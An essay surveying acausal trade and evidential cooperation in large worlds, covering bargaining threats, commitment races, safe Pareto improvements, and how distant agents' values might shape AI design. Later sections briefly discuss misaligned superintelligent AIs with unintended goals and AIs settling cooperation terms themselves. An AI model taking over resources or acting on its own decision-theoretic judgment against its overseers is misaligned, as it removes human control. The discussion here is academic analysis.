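The Nash bargaining solution measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, so a party can improve its share by making disagreement worse for the other. In 1953 Nash considered parties who can each commit to what they will do if there is no deal. Each chooses the act that most improves its share. The threat point is the outcome if they carry out these acts.

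One of Treutlein's examples shows how a threat can change a bargain. Two parties, A and B, get 3 each if they both pursue only their own interests. If they bargain with that outcome as the fallback, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But B can threaten to do something that would leave A with −3 and B with 2. If that becomes the fallback, A gets 2.5 and B gets 4.75. A is then worse off than if the two had never bargained, and B never has to carry out the threat.

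Treutlein also proves that a bargain reached from the threat point is a dependency equilibrium. A could rationally keep to the bargain if it treated its own departure as a sign that B would carry out the threat. The test that makes mutual cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma therefore also allows extortion. Treutlein gives two reasons to doubt that bargaining should start from the threat point. B would have to commit itself to an act that would harm both agents, and it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to be coerced.

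Treutlein thinks threats probably matter even less in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) than in ordinary bargaining. Agents that cooperate through correlation don't make their help conditional on a prediction about a particular partner. An agent considering extortion would also have to treat its decision as evidence that similar agents elsewhere were deciding to extort those who share its values.

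But this protects us only from agents whose decisions are correlated with ours. An agent who reasons quite differently can still threaten us, and an EDT agent who believed the threat would have a reason to give in. Threats could also return when cooperators choose their terms. They need some idea of what each would get without a deal, and a civilisation that could do great harm might think its share should reflect that. Treutlein accepts that threats might be relevant to ECL for the same reason that bargaining is.

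### The race to commit first

If commitments influence those who learn of them, committing early is an advantage. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose acts purely for their expected consequences, regardless of how their situation arose, and calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless this would damage their reputation too much. When two of them drive towards each other in a game of Chicken, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve.

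An agent moves "first" if others learn about its commitment before making their own, regardless of clock time, and they may learn about it by reasoning. A civilisation that thinks carefully about the music-lovers might conclude that they have committed to a very one-sided deal and that its best response is to accept. It would have done better to commit before thinking about them. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it early, when they know little.

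The danger is that both sides will commit to incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Civilisations beyond each other's horizons can never check. Suppose two such civilisations are dividing a gain of 10. Each can demand 6 or settle for 4, and they get nothing if both demand 6. If one side thinks the other will settle with probability *r*, its expected gain is 6*r* from demanding 6 and 4 from settling, so demanding 6 is better when *r* is above two thirds. If each thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to settle, both demand 6 and get nothing.

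Correlation makes this less likely. An agent should settle for 4 if its own demand for 6 would be strong evidence that the other side is also demanding 6. But even agents who are trying to be fair can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. In the earlier example where the music-lovers could gain at most 5 out of 10, the first rule gives them 5 and the second gives us 6.67. If each side insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 11.67, more than the 10 available, and each regards the other as a bully.

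Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could get caught in a commitment race. They would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. He illustrates the danger with a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she had no way to bind herself to the threat. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks they might be, especially if acausal trade is possible.

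*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a simple defence: an agent should avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now says only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster. Avoiding simulation may keep the other side's commitments from influencing an agent, but if both sides do this, they can still commit to incompatible demands.

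### Making conflict less harmful

Parties who can't be sure of agreeing may still be able to make disagreement less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how parties bargain that leave nobody worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so by default both have one, and if both demand the desert they fight a devastating war. Neither government knows what the representatives will do. But each can tell its representative to leave the army at home, on condition that the other government does the same, and to treat a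 clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The table shows the countries' actual payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both hold back** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Because the representatives act as if a clash were still worth −3, they face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. The governments don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or how likely a clash is. The argument holds if representatives never choose an act that is worse whatever the other side does, and if they play games with the same structure in the same way.

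The idea developed from surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose we made ourselves care as much about the music-lovers drawing a picture of a burning forest as about a real fire. If drawing takes less effort than burning, they would rather threaten to draw. We would be as likely to give in as before, but no forest would burn if they carried out the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that this doesn't harm the other side, whereas a commitment never to give in does. But the other side has to believe we have the goal, and a distant civilisation that knew only how forest-lovers usually develop would probably never guess that we had adopted such an odd one.

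Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, find more opportunities for such improvements by letting the parties pay each other. In their version of Chicken, the players lose 9 each if both dare and get 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never normally concede, because swerving is always better. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, so the players have more to share.

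The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper first, and then to carry out acts and payments that depend on what they wrote. If only the first player writes "dare", for instance, the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they use a random device that makes them both dare five times in twelve and both swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each instead of −9. In general, a payoff of *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, which is never lower than before and preserves the game's structure. Distant civilisations can't send money, but each could compensate the other by creating things the other values, such as forests or concerts.

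### Programs that renegotiate

These improvements work only if all parties adopt the same one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study whether programs that can read each other's code would agree on one. Each program first calculates what would happen if they all followed their usual strategies. If the result is wasteful and they all propose the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise they follow their usual strategies.

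In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. Assistants willing to renegotiate could settle on the third slot.

A tough bargainer might refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player can expect to do at least as well by being willing to renegotiate, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for this. To make it easier to find an improvement both sides accept, each program can specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other's set, and the programs choose from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, each player can then secure at least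 the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example. If two sides are dividing a gain of 10, the lowest efficient payoff is zero, so the guarantee only ensures that a player does no worse than if it had surrendered the whole gain, though this is still valuable if the alternative is war.

These programs can see exactly which others are willing to renegotiate, whereas distant civilisations would have to infer this and would also need the same rule for choosing from the overlap. Making conflict less harmful might encourage it. If a clash leaves Aliceland with 1 instead of −3, its government might appoint a more aggressive representative. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* predicts that parties will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage others to raise their demands, but leaves open exactly what that requires.

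### Bargaining that resists threats

Another approach is to choose a bargaining rule that gives threats little weight. Treutlein suggests that work by Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, may be relevant. Diffractor looked for a rule whose result would stay the same if every party gained a button that destroyed the others' utility without reducing its own.

Suppose Bob can choose one of three acts and Alice can only pay him. The first is worth 41 to him and nothing to her. The second is worth 30 to him and 40 to her. The third is worth nothing to him and −100 to her. If Bob can threaten the third act and they split the gains from avoiding it equally, he ends up with 85 and she with −15. Under Diffractor's rule, the third act makes no difference, because Bob would never choose it for its own sake. Alice pays him just over 11 to choose the second act, which leaves him with slightly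 more than the 41 he would get from the first and leaves her with almost 29.

When both parties can act, the rule averages the results of letting each go first. This doesn't remove every incentive to make threats. Diffractor found that a party can still gain from an act that would make every response except surrender very bad for the other side. The gain depends on how much the threatener benefits from surrender, so threatening greater harm doesn't bring a greater reward. This improves on the threat point. But the same bargaining problem can have several solutions under this rule, and agents who can't talk might choose different ones.

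### Taking without giving

Some civilisations might try to benefit from acausal trade without contributing to it. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argued that traders can sample only some of the civilisations in a large universe, so they would base their policies on what was typical. A civilisation that nobody had sampled could then benefit without contributing, and if enough civilisations did this, trade might collapse.

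Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average. A larger universe therefore has more civilisations to do the checking as well as more to check. Each civilisation could help only those it saw helping the civilisations they had simulated. Suppose that a civilisation gives up 1 unit of value to help another, which gains 3. A civilisation that helps everyone it simulates gives up a million units and receives about 3 million. A free rider gives up nothing but receives no help, so it ends up about 2 million units worse off than the civilisation that helps.

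Small samples can catch most free riders. If each civilisation simulated one other at random, about 37 per cent would escape notice. If each simulated ten, fewer than one in 20,000 would, and none could know that it was among them. But to see whether a civilisation helps those it simulates, you have to simulate its simulations, which could take enormous resources. Davidson thinks the arrangement would be stable but leaves open whether civilisations could reach it. If nobody is helping, no civilisation gains by being the only one to start.

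The arrangement also requires rewards that traders can withhold from free riders. If each civilisation wanted monuments to its own dead, traders might be able to build them only for those that contributed. But when the music-lovers protect a forest, every forest-lover benefits, including those that made no music. Only the correlation between their choices then gives forest-lovers a reason to contribute.

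## What distant agents might want and what that would change

The music-lovers in the earlier examples wanted something we knew how to make. But nobody knows what real agents beyond our horizon want, and we can't ask them or watch how they live. To do our part in a compromise, we would have to estimate their values from what we know about a single planet.

### Who counts as a partner

A partner has to care about what happens in places it will never reach, as the music-lovers do. Oesterheld imagines a distant species, the Namuhs, who think about Newcomb-like problems even more readily than we do but care only about other Namuhs. Namuhs could not exist under our laws of physics, so we have nothing to offer them.

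A civilisation that cares only about its own surroundings has no reason to think about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), since it would not benefit from anything that distant strangers did. Our decision to cooperate is therefore no evidence about how it will act. In Finnveden's model, the number of such civilisations does not affect the result.

A compromise with distant agents depends on what Oesterheld calls their far values, meaning their preferences about distant places. An agent's far values can differ from its preferences about things close by. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give little to save children on other continents. Someone might want cannabis to be legal and still be unhappy when their own daughter starts smoking it. For agents who will never meet us, everything that happens here is far away, so we would only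 need to know their far values.

A partner also has to care about outcomes, not only about its own conduct. Many people whose morality consists of rules would still qualify, because people who refuse to lie or kill usually also want others to lie and kill less.

### Humans as a sample

One way to estimate distant agents' values is to look at what humans want for remote places. Psychologists have hardly studied how people feel about alien societies, so Oesterheld turns to construal level theory. According to this theory, people think about anything remote in a similarly abstract way, whether it is far away, far in the future or unlikely. If so, what people want for the distant future is some evidence of what they want for distant planets.

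In 2013 Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of marijuana or success against climate change. Participants predicted effects on crime, technology and people's characters, but only the expectation that a change would make people more caring and moral reliably went with support for it today. If distant agents felt the same way, they would care more about how kind we were than how rich or clever.

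Oesterheld treats the study as an illustration, not a guide to action. Bain and colleagues didn't ask about overall welfare, so kindness may have stood in for it. People also disagree about what being moral involves.

Humans who accept the reasoning behind ECL might be a better sample than humans in general. In surveys of LessWrong's members from 2012 and 2013, about ten times as many people chose one box in Newcomb's problem as chose both. The members were also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But the first people to take up an idea are often atypical. Computer users in 1970 had little in common with computer users today, and on a planet where everyone had heard of ECL, its supporters might have ordinary values.

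Surveying more people would not help much in estimating what distant agents value, because all people belong to one species with one history. If humans hold some value, then evolved minds *can* hold it, and in a large enough universe some distant agents presumably do. But we can't infer from this whether half of all civilisations hold it or one in a trillion, and the terms of a compromise depend on how common it is.

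We would also have to decide whether to serve what others want now or what they would want if they knew more. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water that you know is poisoned, you should refuse, because she wouldn't want it if she knew. But the same reasoning can easily become an excuse for ignoring what others actually want. Someone who sees nature as full of suffering might conclude that environmentalists would agree after enough reflection, and environmentalists could make the same argument in reverse. Oesterheld would let each agent's own views about reflection settle the matter, but admits that we can hardly find out what those views are.

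### What evolution would favour elsewhere

Oesterheld's other method is to study the processes that give agents their values. We can start from a human value and ask whether evolution and social life would tend to produce it on other planets. Few aliens will care about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care about others who can return a favour, since a species can't build a civilisation unless its members work together. This argument assumes that living in groups poses similar problems everywhere, and that evolution usually solves them as it did here. Because we know of only one civilisation, it is easy to make up a story in which some human habit was inevitable.

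Vallstrom (2024) argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that societies, and AIs that evolve, should become more cooperative as they grow richer. They face the same pressure as foragers who share food. A forager with a large haul gives up little by sharing with one who found nothing, because the last part of a big haul is worth much less than the first. When their luck reverses, the other forager shares in return and both survive, while a forager who never shared starves. Vallstrom adds that beyond a certain point, societies and AIs would gain little from more resources, which might explain why we see no sign that anyone has colonised whole galaxies.

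The evidence comes from humans and is mixed. Vallstrom cites a finding that young Americans' cooperativeness has risen for 61 years. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another can reject the split, people reject unfair offers less often when the sum is larger. Vallstrom counts this as greater cooperation. But in some of the same experiments, people offered smaller shares of larger sums, and in other experiments, people were more willing to lie when the rewards were larger.

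Even if the argument is right, it mainly predicts how agents treat those who can help them in return. A society could be generous to its neighbours but indifferent to everyone it will never meet. Vallstrom expects old societies to leave most of the universe alone, and notes that we would hardly blame them for failing to help the dinosaurs. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that has taken over its region and faces no rivals, because nothing would then select for cooperation.

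Selection might instead favour expansion. Civilisations that spread would hold more territory, so their values would carry more weight in a compromise that took account of what each party could contribute. Oesterheld therefore gives less weight to the values of civilisations that destroy themselves or choose not to colonise space. But we have never observed a civilisation doing either. The sky would look empty whether most civilisations were content with a few planets or there were none within sight. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that assumptions about aliens' motives for expanding need better grounding.

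### AIs with goals that nobody intended

Many distant agents may be AIs rather than evolved beings. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to build superintelligent AI eventually, because evolved minds are hard to maintain or improve. Some of those AIs may be misaligned.

Human psychology and evolution are little help in predicting what such AIs would want. We would need to know how often alignment fails and which goals the failures produce, but we have no superintelligence to study. Today's language models are a poor substitute because they learned from human writing.

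How much the AIs' goals vary matters as much as how many AIs there are. If each alignment failure produced a different strange goal, each goal would be so rare that serving it would achieve almost nothing. But the AIs sharing a goal could be among the largest groups in the universe if most failures produced that goal, though our choices might be only weak evidence about theirs.

### How accurate a guess has to be

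A rough idea of what others want may not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, meaning that a small omission can ruin the result. In his example, a mind that understands everything we value except our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with endless repetitions of one excellent experience.

Oesterheld thinks this overstates the danger, since a boring but happy world is still much better than one full of misery. He adds that ECL doesn't require us to please any particular species. Suppose we aim at one set of values and miss. If civilisations' values form small clusters with nothing in between, we have probably made something that nobody wants. If their values are spread fairly evenly across some region, we have helped different strangers from the ones we had in mind, which is just as good. But we can't infer from human religions and political movements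 how values are distributed across the universe as a whole.

Finnveden's estimate that a benefit to a random civilisation's values is worth about 18 per cent as much as the same benefit to our own depends on a similar guess. Finnveden gives a one-third chance that our values will turn out to be simple, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible, and supposes that a third of evolved civilisations would then share them. Otherwise our values depend on many accidents of our history, and a benefit to a random civilisation's values would be worth perhaps 10 per cent as much to us. The average is

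1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18

No observation fixes any of these inputs.

### Fewer contests over values

Proponents of ECL nevertheless think it should change what we do. One change would be to put less effort into promoting our own values at the expense of others', because this restraint is evidence that agents with the opposite priorities are holding back elsewhere too. Oesterheld makes an exception for a society whose values are far from the average among cooperators, where campaigning to bring its values closer to that average could help everyone.

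Finnveden accepts the argument but doubts that it much affects today's most important rivalries, because the competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, is not mainly about different visions for the universe.

Acausal cooperation matters more between people who mainly want to create good lives and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Finnveden suggests that they should help each other when it is easy, avoid projects that would do the other side considerable harm, and choose their work a little less by their values and more by what they are comparatively good at.

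ECL could also give people a reason to make peace between others. Suppose two groups on Earth are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Someone who cares about neither group has no ordinary reason to intervene. But if both groups' values are equally common among distant cooperators, this person should treat the two payoffs as equally important. The total is 4 if both groups cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so it is worth persuading either group to cooperate.

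If one of the two groups accepts ECL, it should maximise the same total, and cooperating adds 1 to that total whatever the other group does. But in a repeated game, unconditional cooperation would encourage the other group to keep defecting, so Oesterheld thinks some punishment may still be necessary.

### More weight on widely shared goals

Oesterheld also recommends working on goals that many agents share. People share some concerns, such as welfare and fairness, but have others that are specific to their own group. Serving one group's loyalties does little for anyone else and may offend as many distant agents as it pleases. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* similarly favours encouraging ECL because it could lead agents to produce goods that everyone values a little.

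Oesterheld applies this to a theory by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberals mostly value the first two, while conservatives value all five. Oesterheld argues for promoting care and fairness, because the other three usually concern a particular nation, leader or holy book.

The conclusion is a little too convenient, since the people on Earth most interested in ECL are mostly liberals. But Oesterheld, who is mainly a utilitarian, concludes that utilitarians should give more weight to things other than welfare because most cooperators probably do, so the argument doesn't simply confirm what he already believed. Agents who can't observe one another may also disagree about what is fair.

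Preventing suffering may be another widely shared goal, since many agents might agree that suffering is bad while disagreeing about what makes a good future. In Finnveden's example, ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, but your choices are only half as strongly correlated with theirs. Work on preventing suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to other work. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the correlation could be weaker still.

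ECL might also make it slightly less urgent to prevent human extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens could use some of the space that we would have settled. Finnveden estimates that they would never reach about a third of that space. There is perhaps a one-third chance that no other intelligent species would evolve on Earth to replace us. Together, these estimates imply that about a tenth of the space would stay empty on average, so even if we valued everyone's goals as much as our own, preventing extinction would keep about a tenth of its value. Finnveden doubts that ECL would make us value a random alien's goals more than half as much as ours, and so expects preventing extinction to keep at least half its value.

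### The character of AI systems

The largest changes concern AI, because future AI systems may control far more resources than we do and know far more about what distant agents want. Aligning AI with human values helps distant agents only if they approve of those values. Oesterheld imagines a society of billions of happy, artistic aliens who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. Humans who cared about such distant beings would probably care about the victims too, and distant agents might similarly care about how we treat animals.

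One proposal is to program an AI to serve the combined values of all cooperators in the universe, but if ECL turned out to be a mistake, the AI would waste our resources on strangers. Oesterheld prefers to make sure that the AI reasons well about decision theory and can work out a compromise itself. It could then correct our mistakes, or stop compromising if it discovered nobody else existed. He thinks this approach could be among the most effective things altruists can do.

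Such an AI would still need to start with good values. Suppose *m* equally powerful civilisations each build an AI, and all the AIs adopt the same compromise between their values. Each civilisation's values then determine 1/*m* of what the *m* AIs do, which is as much influence as controlling one AI completely. A civilisation that gave its AI the wrong values would lose that influence.

Developers could try to ensure that an AI would be willing to compromise and free of spite even if its alignment failed. Finnveden thinks ECL makes this kind of work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. A misaligned AI that accepted ECL might even spare humanity and leave us a solar system, but only if some distant agents wanted young civilisations to survive more than they wanted whatever else the AI could do for them with the same resources.

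### Doing what we would have done anyway

A sceptic can accept that our choices are correlated with those of distant agents, which Buhler and DiGiovanni doubt, and still think that we shouldn't change what we do. We understand our own values far better than anyone else's, so we may contribute most by continuing to serve our own.

The exchange of 10 forests for 25 concerts shows how much depends on the accuracy of our guesses. Suppose that there are equal numbers of two kinds of civilisation, that everyone's choices match, and that each kind has to guess what the other wants. A right guess, with probability *t*, produces 25 units of what the others value. A harmful guess, with probability *h*, destroys 25 units, and any other guess achieves nothing. For every 10 units we lose, we can then expect to gain

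25 × (*t* − *h*)

If 60 per cent of guesses are right and 20 per cent do harm, we gain 10, which only offsets what we gave up. If 40 per cent are right and 10 per cent do harm, we gain 7.5 and would have done better to carry on as before.

Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth want many different things, and we have no reason to think that our own values are the most common elsewhere. If everyone on Earth had the same values, it might be reasonable to give little weight to any others. This is a good answer to someone who gives their own values extra weight only because they are familiar, but it doesn't answer the point about competence. We could still be much better at serving our own values than at serving equally common ones that we barely understand.

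A better reply is that some options require little sacrifice and are acceptable to almost everyone. If helping others means giving up 1 unit instead of 10, it is worthwhile whenever right guesses exceed harmful ones by more than 4 percentage points. Preventing wars and needless cruelty would probably pass this test. We could also start with value systems found on Earth, since some distant civilisations presumably hold similar ones. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), an explanation of ECL, Chi and Aldred favour leaving the details to the future and, for now, choosing acts that help a wide range of values while giving up little of our own. Many people already support such acts for ordinary reasons, so the sceptic is partly right that little would change.

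### Can it wait?

Chi and Aldred think that part of the question of what distant agents value is urgent, even if later generations will know more about it, because we may lose the chance to influence what AI systems do about ECL. We might build a misaligned AI, or the people in charge of an aligned one might forbid it to consider the subject. An AI with the right values might also make serious mistakes when it first reasons about something so unlike its training. And if our influence over others shrinks as we learn more about them, we may need to commit early.

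They add that trying to make AI cooperative is itself a cooperative act, which makes it evidence that other civilisations are trying too. Some of those civilisations will fail, but all will benefit from the ones that succeed.

The case for urgency depends on whether what we do now affects the view of ECL that AI systems eventually reach. More capable Claude models tend to be more favourable towards evidential decision theory, which is weak evidence that AI systems might reach the same view whatever we do. Chi and Aldred also accept that work on ECL could take effort away from alignment.

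Wei Dai doubts that we could do much in time anyway. The obvious plan is to give AI systems a decision theory that recommends ECL, but decision theory has many open problems and progress is slow. Dai thinks we are unlikely to solve them well enough to trust an AI with a theory we chose, and would rather make AI systems good at philosophy and have them settle decision theory before they decide anything as important as whether to cooperate with distant civilisations.

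Chi agreed with much of this, and cited the lack of exciting ideas for what to do as one reason for not working on ECL full time. Dai's plan fits Oesterheld's preference for letting an AI find the compromise itself, but we would still have to make an AI that is good at philosophy and recognise when we had succeeded.
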